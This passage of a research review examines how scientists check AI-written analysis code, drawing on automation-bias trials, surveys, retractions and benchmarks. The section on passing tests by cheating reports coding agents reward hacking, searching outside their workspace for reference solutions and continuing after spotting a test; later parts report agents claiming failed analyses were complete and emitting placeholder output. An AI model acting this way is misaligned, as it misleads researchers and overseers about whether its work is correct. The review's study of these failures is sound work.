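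Developers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a drop of 17%. Anthropic's summary of the study gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. The gap was largest for finding errors and smallest for reading code, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

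Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the AI also seems to have mattered. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

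The quiz measured knowledge of the library, not whether anyone would have approved faulty code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing that by having people search for planted bugs. Its 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and another with an AI chat, without knowing that they would have to examine the programs later. An experimenter then added bugs to both. On average, participants found 11% more of the bugs in the program they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. People who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well, but here too they had chosen how to work, so their way of working may not have caused the difference.

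A skilled programmer who delegates the writing may therefore become somewhat worse at checking that code. The loss is modest in these experiments, and a researcher who could never have written the code has no such skill to lose. But a researcher who delegates everything also misses practice that might have taught them to find errors.

### Which of the operators' mistakes a novice can make

Most of the World Bank candidates did not look for the error, though they could have recognised it. The marketing professionals had to check and were reminded to do so eight times, but most still did not recognise what was wrong. A reminder to check could therefore have helped the candidates much more than another one would have helped the professionals.

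Manzey and colleagues found that trained operators accepted an aid's wrong diagnosis when they left the check incomplete, looked at the readings without taking them in, or saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Their training made them unlikely to misunderstand the readings, but someone without it might also accept a wrong diagnosis for that reason.

| What went wrong | Possible for someone who cannot interpret the evidence? | Would more care have prevented the error? |
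|---|---|---|
| The person left the check incomplete | Yes | No |
| The person looked without taking it in | Yes | No |
| The person discounted contrary evidence | No | Does not apply |
| The person took it in but did not understand it | Yes | No |

A person can discount contrary evidence only if they recognize it as contrary. A biologist who sees 200 rows in the merged table, but does not know what errors the table could still contain, is therefore not discounting evidence.

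The first two failures can happen to anyone, but they cause a person to miss a fault only if that person would otherwise have caught it. A novice may skip half of a script or read it without paying attention, but this makes no difference if the novice would not have recognised the fault after an hour of close reading. A log of what people opened would still show incomplete checking, so researchers who record only checking will attribute to inattention errors that people would have missed anyway because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

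In the formula for undetected errors, extra checking reduces errors in proportion to the detection rate d, so it removes none when the person checking cannot interpret the evidence and d is zero.

Most researchers can interpret at least some of the evidence. The students who sensed that a function was wrong but could not say why had seen part of a contradiction. A person in that position can talk themselves out of a correct suspicion, and a fluent explanation from the AI would make that easier. The third failure is therefore possible again, in a weaker form, when someone partly understands the evidence.

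The answer also depends on the check. The biologist cannot interpret the merge script but can interpret a count of distinct patients. A biologist who knows about this check but skips it makes the same mistake as an operator who does not open a reading, and a reminder should help. A biologist who does not know about the check needs someone to suggest it.

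## What researchers report doing, and errors that reached publication

Participants in checking experiments don't choose the code they check, and they usually know it may be wrong. Scientists doing everyday research decide for themselves how closely to check their code. Evidence of what they do comes mostly from surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and from errors that are eventually discovered.

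### Who feels more productive

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 868 scientists who program as part of their research. The researchers recruited in July and August 2025 through newsletters and online groups for research software, and through a mailing list of 18,851 University of Michigan employees. Nearly all respondents worked in the United States, 331 were graduate students, and the median respondent had programmed for seven years. Recruiting this way probably missed many of the people most relevant to this report, because a biologist who has an AI write all their code may not think of that as programming and is unlikely to read a newsletter about research software.

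Students used AI for programming more than other groups, and use fell slightly with experience (correlation −0.12). Of the 609 users who named their main tool, 78% chose a general chat tool, usually ChatGPT. Only 17 named a coding agent, either Claude Code or Cursor. The survey therefore mostly describes people who copied code out of a chat window.

Users rated nine statements about their main tool, such as whether they finished tasks faster with it, and O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.9. Scores were higher among people with less programming experience. They were also higher among people who made less use of testing, code review and version control (keeping a record of every change to the code). The two factors interacted, and the fitted model is

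perceived productivity = 4.45 − 0.217P − 0.554L + 0.207PL

where P is a score for using these practices and L is the base-10 logarithm of years of programming plus one. For a beginner who uses none of the practices, P and L are both 0 and the model predicts 4.45. For someone with nine years' experience and no such practices, it predicts 3.90. At a practice score of 2.7, it predicts about 3.9 for both the beginner and the person with nine years' experience. It is therefore the combination of inexperience and weak habits that goes with feeling especially productive.

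O'Brien and colleagues suggest that formal practices may partly compensate for inexperience, since a beginner whose tests fail or whose colleague objects sees the tool more realistically. But the statistical model explains only 4% of the variation in scores, and beginners may also be right that they gain the most.

The strongest predictor of perceived productivity was the number of generated lines that people typically accepted at once. The correlation was 0.31, and it was still 0.28 after the researchers removed a statement about producing more lines of code. They conclude that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate. But some respondents generated a skeleton and planned to rewrite much of it, so accepting a long block is not always careless.

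The survey measured how productive people felt, and nobody examined their code. A researcher whose code silently drops patients when merging data could feel more productive than a careful colleague who spends time fixing such errors. The high average also partly reflects who gave a rating, because people who disliked the tools never reached the productivity questions. Of the 210 non-users who explained their choice, 40 mentioned inaccurate code or answers.

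### How researchers decide that code is acceptable

The same survey asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they had decided the output was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, from September 2026, analyses their 527 accounts, 506 of which contained enough detail to classify. Many mentioned more than one check.

| How respondents judged the code | Share of accounts |
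|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

The most common task was data handling, which includes merges. Of the 121 accounts of it, 26 mentioned no check beyond running the code, which would not expose a silent error. Others described much better checks. One respondent ran the code on two small files made so that the right answer was obvious. A biologist could do this without reading any code, and it would expose the faulty merge if the small files included a patient with two blood tests or a patient number in a different format.

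The percentages probably understate what people did, since someone who writes "I ran it" may also have looked at the results. But embarrassment may have led some to claim checks they had skipped. Only 2.8% mentioned test suites, but 28.7% of the same sample said they used unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, at least about half the time. Few seem to have thought of these tests when describing how they judged an AI's code.

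The number of different checks researchers reported was almost unrelated to their years of programming (correlation −0.03). Experienced programmers might still check better without reporting more kinds of checks, because "inspected the output" covers both glancing at a table and counting distinct patients.

### Deference to the tool

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task alone, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the tool's output. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with experience (correlation 0.28), while confidence in the tool did not change (−0.01). The two were equal, on average, at about 3.7 years of programming; less experienced people tended to rate the tool above themselves, and more experienced people did the reverse.

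This finding weighs against the idea that novices accept AI-written code because they overrate their own programming. The less experienced scientists were deferring to a tool they considered better at programming than they were. They may well have been right, since a chat model in 2025 could write better code than many people in their second year of programming. They trusted the tool no more than experienced programmers did, but they had less confidence in themselves.

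The pattern is a weak average tendency. Experience accounts for about 4% of the variation in the gap between the two ratings, so many beginners must have rated themselves above the tool. Respondents also chose which task to describe, and few would choose one for which they had not trusted the tool enough to use it.

Respondents were modest about their programming but fairly confident that they could evaluate the output, with an average confidence of about 4.1 out of 5. Experience explained only about 3% of the variation in that confidence, so beginners as a group cannot have been far below the average. Many people apparently felt unable to write the code but able to judge it. Such confidence could lead a novice to approve a faulty merge. The survey can't show that the confidence was misplaced, because it did not test how well respondents could evaluate code.

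People who reported more checks were no more confident in evaluating the output (a correlation of 0.05), which suggests that this confidence didn't come from checking. It correlated instead with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). Those two ratings were uncorrelated with each other, so together they explain about 20% of the variation in confidence in evaluating the output (0.33² + 0.30² = 0.20).

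*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* offers two explanations. Trust may partly replace verification, so that people feel sure of their judgment because they expected the code to be right. Or there may be a connection that the written accounts don't show because they leave out too many checks.

People were most confident when the task was a plot, at 4.3 on average. One respondent called such output "literally visually validated". Checking by eye is reasonable if the request was to change the colours of the bars, but not if the plot shows merged data, like the biologist's.

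### What the chat logs contained

O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 scientists at the University of Michigan and asked for logs of their conversations with AI models, which ten of them supplied. Eleven said they ran generated code and inspected the results. Four also relied on the model's own explanations. One of them accepted an unfamiliar function partly because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Most were confident that they could catch mistakes, but the logs and interviews revealed three cases in which someone had accepted code that did not do what they needed or had not understood a choice the AI made for them:

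- A doctoral student with six years of programming experience asked ChatGPT to reproduce the signal processing in a published paper. The code smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been. A block labelled "merge close bursts" merged nothing. The student noticed neither problem until O'Brien asked about the code.
- A staff researcher with one year's experience asked which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling. But the two did different things: one told participants to turn up the volume and try again, and the other allowed up to two more attempts without mentioning the volume.
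- A postdoctoral researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a script of about 250 lines that controlled cameras. ChatGPT also removed the lines that turned the cameras on, and the researcher discovered the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight.

Only the camera error was noticeable without a deliberate check. The student with the smoothing error was well past the four-year mark and could have caught the wrong window length by comparing one number with the paper. That looks more like an operator failing to read a gauge than a novice lacking knowledge. The staff researcher, who could not read the laboratory's code when starting the job, is closer to the novice.

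The models in these logs date from about 2024. Data from 14 volunteers cannot establish how often scientists miss errors, but O'Brien argues that three cases in so few logs suggest missed errors are not rare.

### Retractions for code errors

Scientists published wrong results from faulty code long before AI could write code. In 2015, Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham retracted a widely reported study that had linked wives' illnesses to a higher risk of divorce. Their code had counted people who dropped out of the survey as divorced. After they corrected the error, the link remained only for heart problems. As in the biologist's case, the code mishandled people who were missing from part of the data and still produced a believable result.

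*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites that retraction and another from 2016, when the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* withdrew a comparison of randomised breast cancer trials with data from American cancer registries. In a third, more damaging case, Geoffrey Chang's structural biology laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute retracted five papers after discovering that a data-processing program had reversed a sign, which turned the laboratory's protein structures inside out. The laboratory found the error in 2006, five years after the first of the papers appeared.

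Outsiders helped expose both Karraker and Latham's mistake and Chang's. Other sociologists could not reproduce the divorce figures, and another laboratory published the structure of a related protein that did not fit Chang's. No crash or odd-looking result stopped either group from publishing.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced a retraction to AI-written analysis code. The nearest case is in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three preprints in October because of errors, less than 24 hours after posting them. The manuscripts were AI-written proofs on well-known open problems, which attract quick expert scrutiny that few laboratories' analysis scripts receive.

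In *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, Sokolov found that Retraction Watch tagged 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 as involving computer-aided or computer-generated content. The tag doesn't indicate whether AI wrote the code behind a paper or whether that code was wrong, so these retractions can't be used to count published errors caused by AI-written code.

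### How often current models get scientific code wrong

Tests with known answers show that AI-written scientific code often contains errors. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested 15 models in November on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend or break by dividing them into small pieces. When the models could not run their code, Claude Fable 5.1 got 87.1% of attempts right, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each got 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 32.9%.

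A novice is more likely to use an agent that runs and tests its code before handing it over. Hamdi and colleagues also gave the tasks to agents based on six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Of 1,020 runs, 926 ended with submitted code, and 249 of those submissions (about 27%) were wrong. Users would probably have seen no sign of most of these errors, since the agents had tested their work and declared it finished. In one of the two set-ups, an agent could submit only after its latest run had finished without an error.

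The agents' tests missed errors for several reasons, often at once. In 73% of the wrong submissions the tests covered too little, and in 70% they relied on generic consistency checks. In 28.5% the tests contained the same mistake as the code, so they did not catch it. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the failures, and three of them fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases. Even so, researchers have good reason not to rely on an agent's report that all tests pass when the agent wrote both the code and the tests. A model that writes good code also does not always write good tests. Only 49.9% of the tests that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

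The average also hides large differences between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models got one mesh-building task right every time, but only four of 75 attempts to derive the mathematical functions for a particular kind of triangular element succeeded. An engineer might guess which task is harder, but someone from another field would see two scripts that both appear to work.

Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) corrected defects in a widely used set of research-level coding problems and retested twelve frontier models in August. Accuracy on complete problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%, though the best model still failed about one in twelve. The original benchmark had marked a lot of correct code as wrong. Other benchmarks may have similar defects, including those used to count silent errors in *Fail Loudly*.

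### Fewer crashes, and errors that look right

As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be silent. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), which tested AI-written programs for problems in quantum computing, found that weaker models mostly failed to produce code that ran, while stronger models tended to fail by giving inaccurate numbers. The high performers included GPT-5.2, which was already an old model by late 2026.

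This makes running the code, the check that scientists mention most, less useful. In an invented example, an older model gets 40 scripts in 100 wrong, of which 30 crash and ten fail silently, so running the code exposes 75% of the errors. A newer model gets 12 wrong, of which two crash and ten fail silently, so running the code exposes only 17%. A researcher who only runs the code would miss ten errors with either model, even though the newer one is much better.

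Crashes also remind people that the AI makes mistakes, much as a single failure made the AutoCAMS students more careful. A researcher whose AI-written scripts always run gets few such reminders.

Large error counts can omit this change. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classified 86,726 errors in AI-written code, but it covered only errors that stopped the code from compiling or running, not incorrect outputs.

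Studies in biology give examples of silent errors. *EpiBench* (2026), a June test of agents on data about chemical marks on DNA, traced many failures to choices that were plausible in general but wrong for the data at hand. For example, one kind of file has two rows for the same DNA site, and treating them as independent sites changed the statistics, as the repeated blood tests did in the biologist's merge. In *OmicsBench* (2026), an October test on larger biological analyses, the agents' most common failure was submitting far too many or too few results. Grok 4.3 produced synthetic or placeholder output in 20% of its classified failures, compared with at most 7% for any other combination of model and software.

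A mistake can also enter before the agent writes any code. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a library of tools for scientific agents, and confirmed 91 cases in which a tool appeared to work but returned incomplete information. Missing data and inconsistent searches were the most frequent problems. Reading the agent's script would not expose them, because the script itself could be correct.

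Agents seldom warn of such failures when they finish. In *BIABench*, 32 of the 36 runs that delivered an analysis scoring below 0.1 out of 1 ended with a claim that the work was complete. This count excludes two agents whose closing messages came from the surrounding software.

A sound-looking process was also a poor guide to whether the result was correct. An AI judge's ratings of each run's methods and quality control correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the results (0.29, or 0.09 without the runs that failed almost completely). A cell biologist's ratings of 20 runs were no better. A researcher who reviews an agent's report step by step and finds every step sensible has therefore learned little about whether the numbers are right.

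### Passing tests by cheating

An agent can also write incorrect code that passes the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments with agents based on six frontier models, each given a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade the agents from tampering with tests or writing special cases for them, but an agent could still cheat, for example by making its code return the wrong answer.

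*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) describes cheating as pervasive among frontier coding models. Models differed in how often they cheated and how far they went, and some continued after recognising that they were in a test environment. Hamdi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in preliminary runs with scientific code, where some agents searched outside their workspace for the reference solutions and the researchers had to isolate the agents.

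Most of this evidence comes from programming benchmarks, where passing tests is the whole goal, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat in a laboratory's daily work. But it complicates Peng's advice to build expectations into an analysis. If a biologist tells an agent that the merged table must contain 200 different patients and 20 are missing, the agent could invent them instead of reporting the gap. The biologist would do better to count the patients without telling the agent what number to expect, then look up a few in the original tables.

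### Errors nobody has found

Retraction records show an error in AI-written code only if someone finds the error, the journal retracts the paper, and the notice mentions AI. Suppose 10,000 papers rely on AI-written analysis code and 5% of them reach a wrong conclusion because of it. If other researchers find one in 50 of those 500 errors, journals retract half of the affected papers, and one notice in five mentions AI, the public record will contain a single case. These numbers are invented, but the record could miss almost all of the wrong papers without any of the rates being extreme.

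Journals may correct few errors, even those that are easy to check. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,810 papers with at least one reference to a publication that does not exist. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of them, none because of the references. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, but finding an error in an analysis usually takes the code, the data and a reason to repeat the work. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 22% of scientists said they always publish their code, but fewer than 10% said that scientists outside their group reuse it most of the time or always.

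Reviewers who see only the finished manuscript have even less information to work with. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that assessors found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers generated by nine AI agents, and concluded that checks of the final manuscript have limits. Integrity defects are a broader category than coding errors, and the agents produced these papers for a benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence about papers by scientists who use AI for part of an analysis.

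Errors can also take years to find. The error in Chang's first faulty structure took five, and a similar delay would keep errors from 2024 hidden until 2029. Some retractions for "coding errors" may already involve AI-written code, since journals need not state in the notice who or what wrote the code. The errors that are found are not a representative sample, because surprising results get more scrutiny.

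Surveys also miss errors that respondents have not noticed. If the student with the doubled smoothing window had filled in a questionnaire before the interview, they would probably have reported that the task went well.

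## Trials of verification friction with automated aids and AI advice

Trials can show what makes people check outputs, because experimenters give a safeguard to some people, withhold it from others, and count the wrong outputs each group accepts. Surveys and chat logs lack this comparison, so they cannot show what would have made the student check the smoothing window against the published paper.

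In the formula for undetected errors, a safeguard can raise the check rate, so that people look at more outputs, or the detection rate, so that they recognise more of the errors they look at. It can also reduce the time and effort each check takes, which may lead people to check more without being told to. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards meant to raise the check rate, often with people who could already recognise the errors.

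### Telling people to verify

Skitka's report to NASA includes a second experiment with the simulated flights. Its 144 students formed 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews. All of them had the automated aid, which over four flights failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. In the two-person crews, the second member helped to watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

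| What Skitka told the crews | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check directives against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check directives | 3.31 |
| They must check directives, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the training had a significant effect, and only on commission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the safeguards significantly changed that average.

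The "Verify" prompt appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it gave crews no reason to check some more carefully than others. It is more surprising that adding a second crew member didn't help. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event less than 10% of the time, which would have cut omission errors to about 0.6 out of six. But people often put less effort into a shared task, and the co-pilots also had their arithmetic to do.

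The students in Skitka's first experiment noticed nearly every event when they worked without the aid. If the students in this trial could read the instruments equally well, the share of wrong directives they rejected is roughly the share they checked. On that assumption, the explanation and the order to verify together raised the share checked from 36% to 57%.

The explanation's effect beyond that of the order is less certain. Skitka reports that crews who received both made significantly fewer errors than crews who received only the order. But scores varied so much within each group that the difference of 0.72 errors is only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming 32 crews in each group. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, but is much less likely to produce the gap of 1.25 between the first and third groups.

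Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directives. But those crews made a third fewer commission errors than crews with ordinary training, and a brief explanation takes little time.

The explanation may have failed to reduce omission errors because people must already be watching the gauges to notice a problem the aid misses, whereas a wrong directive at least prompts them to look. A preflight lesson can more easily teach people how to respond to a message than keep them attentive between messages.

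*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a more recent set of three experiments, also supports telling people about an aid's mistakes. Participants classified tissue samples from fictitious patients with help from a biased AI, and a warning reduced how much of its bias they adopted. The researchers invented the disease and the samples so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge.

### Accountability and incentives

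In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people showed less automation bias if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability had made no significant difference to the professional pilots Mosier and colleagues tested two years earlier, perhaps because pilots already answer for their mistakes at work. Scientists are probably more like the pilots, because they put their names on their papers.

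In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in one experiment and incentives with feedback in another. Both changed how well people reasoned overall, but a faulty AI still lowered accuracy in both experiments.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Experiencing an aid's failure may teach people more than hearing that it could fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

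For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. These students recorded the faults they noticed, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. Everyone then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults, in which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

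| Failure during the test | Error rate after training with missed alarms | Error rate after a warning only |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first row corresponds to about two students out of 11 and eight out of ten, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second missed alarm, when the students who had received only a warning had by then experienced a real failure. The trained students therefore learned from training what the others learned from the first real failure, but without the risk of harm.

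About three quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the last fault, even though all of them had already experienced at least two missed alarms and those trained with missed alarms had experienced four. The students trained with missed alarms monitored the system more closely when nothing seemed wrong, opening 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the other students. But when the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check it.

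Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory that had the reverse result. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely when there was no alarm. In both experiments, students seem to have learned that one function of the aid was unreliable without becoming more suspicious of its other functions. That is reasonable, but it means practice may help only with the kind of failure practised. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function. A researcher who has caught an AI using the wrong column might similarly learn to check column names but still not think to count patients.

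With only 23 people, the experiment could have missed a modest carry-over. The evidence that practice helps is stronger when the later failure is the same kind as the earlier one. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, the half who had already encountered one wrong diagnosis made only two of the 11 commission errors.

The early failure also led students to check more. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports on the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours. Students who had seen it fail left 2.6% of the necessary readings unopened, and the others left 8.0%. The difference lasted throughout, even though trust in the aid partly recovered. Among the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues, the benefit of seeing a failure seemed to fade after a single correct task, although that estimate came from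 only six people. The AutoCAMS students may have kept the habit more easily because they had a firm instruction to check every diagnosis and knew which readings to open.

AutoCAMS also made failures obvious. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, and the experimenter told students in the missed-alarm experiment about faults they had overlooked. Silent errors in code give no such feedback, so researchers may learn very little about them from experience alone.

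### Whether the same people make both errors

The 2008 experiment bears directly on whether overreliance in one setting predicts overreliance in another, because students' checking habits predicted later mistakes of the same kind. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right, students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected it opened 89%.

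But students who accepted the wrong diagnosis were no more likely than the others to have missed the unannounced faults, and they had watched the system just as closely between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. The sample is too small to establish that, because a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Still, if one kind of overreliance does not clearly predict another in the same person using the same aid on the same afternoon, there is less reason to expect a strong correlation between accepting faulty code and accepting an AI's wrong diagnosis.

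### Delaying the AI's advice

Trials with AI advice have mostly tested ways to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by how much it reduced carbohydrates and how similar it tasted.

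Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its advice immediately, in one version with a note about how confident the AI was. The three remaining groups met some form of friction:

- In one group, participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- In the third, they made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.

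Buçinca and colleagues call all three measures cognitive forcing functions, although only the last requires people to make their own judgment. Overall, the measures significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation at once, but participants still followed some wrong advice when they would have done better alone.

The versions that reduced overreliance most were also the ones participants found hardest, liked least and trusted least. A laboratory that let its members choose their own safeguards might therefore get the weakest ones. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, thinks that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may accept more friction because the stakes are high. Users making routine decisions, in Riva's view, typically abandon systems that demand effort. Research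 code could fit either case, since a script may feel routine even when an important result depends on it.

Forcing also helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that means being motivated to think hard. Buçinca and colleagues looked for this difference because a safeguard that mainly helps people who already like to think can widen the gap between them and everyone else.

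The meals task suited this kind of friction because someone who paused to think had a good chance of noticing when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because ordinary people can reason about it, and each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest.

### When a second thought does not help

Forcing measures did less well in a harder task. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing measures did not reduce the bias in people's decisions, particularly among those with a low need for cognition.

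One likely reason is that thinking longer could not have helped participants tell whether a recommendation was wrong. They had no direct measure of how violent a patient would be, and a biased recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. People can detect the bias only by comparing many cases that differ in little except, for example, the patient's race. Friction that makes people consider each case more carefully raises the check rate but may leave the detection rate close to zero.

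Changing the form of the advice worked better in a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The race and religion of the man in crisis varied at random. When the AI flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending what to do, people's decisions stayed unbiased. The flag left them to decide for themselves, which is also the purpose of asking people to answer first.

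Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a different safeguard, a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user when the chatbot seems to be manipulating them. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation. At set points, the chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattering them or favouring one brand. Without a safeguard, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%.

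When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no safeguard or with the warning alone. Each group had only 30 people, so the study doesn't show that the writing did harm, but it gives no sign that it helped.

This warning succeeded where Skitka's "Verify" prompt failed, probably because it appeared only when the program had found something, and so did part of the detecting for the user. Few participants recognised the manipulation themselves, and 80% never flagged any of it. Users who come to depend on such a warning could miss whatever the program misses, just as Skitka's students missed unannounced events.

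Need for cognition mattered in several of these studies. Shaw and Nave found that people with less of it, and people who trusted AI more, deferred to the AI more often. Need for cognition is therefore more promising than overconfidence as a trait that could link overreliance across tasks. But none of these experiments gave the same people two different oversight tasks, so they do not show that the trait predicts who will fail at both.

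### Questions about an AI's plan

An AI agent often presents a plan before it starts work, so the user can object early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions at this stage with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, one group had to identify assumptions the plan left unstated, another had to work out how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Participants then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use.

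The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if question gave no further benefit and may have been harmful, yet participants thought it was the more helpful question. As in the meals experiment, people's opinions of a safeguard poorly predicted how well it worked.

Ghosh and colleagues take the result as a reason to direct people towards analysing an argument instead of testing hypotheses about it. The assumptions question may also have improved detection because it directed people to the places where a plan is likely to be wrong. A what-if question can lead to an interesting answer about a step that was already sound. In the biologist's merge, the plan assumes that each patient had one blood test, and a biologist can see without reading any code that this might be false.

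The participants could understand the plans and drafts they were judging, so the experiment does not show that the question would help someone who cannot understand them. Listing assumptions also takes some knowledge of what usually goes wrong. A biologist might never think to check whether both tables use the same format for patient numbers.

### Making a check cheaper than the task

Explanations meant to help people judge an AI's answers often only make the AI seem more competent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself.

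Finding the way out of a maze, for example, can take minutes, but checking whether a marked route runs into a wall takes seconds. Checking a written description of the route may take as long as solving the maze, and most people will then either trust the answer or ignore it.

Buçinca and colleagues gave a different reason for the failure of explanations. They argued that people avoid the effort of evaluating each explanation and rely on a general impression of the AI, so an interface has to force them to think. In both accounts people are reluctant to spend effort, but the remedies differ. The results from Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people will check willingly if checking is easy enough.

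*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies comparing partial and full explanations of AI advice. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw the AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial explanation that left them to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, where a good explanation makes an answer easy to check, withholding part of it seems to do more harm than good.

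The trade-off between effort and benefit can be written as a simple rule, which is an illustration and does not come from these studies. As before, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and d the detection rate. Let L be the loss from an error that slips through, and k the cost of a check, both measured in time. A check is worth making when

e × d × L > k

Suppose one output in ten is wrong and an undetected error takes ten hours to repair. For someone who catches 90% of the errors they look at, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.9 × 600 = 54 minutes. For someone who catches 20%, it saves only 12 minutes. A novice at the lower rate who spends an hour puzzling over a script therefore loses time on average, and skipping that hour may be sensible. A one-minute check that the novice can interpret saves far more time than it takes.

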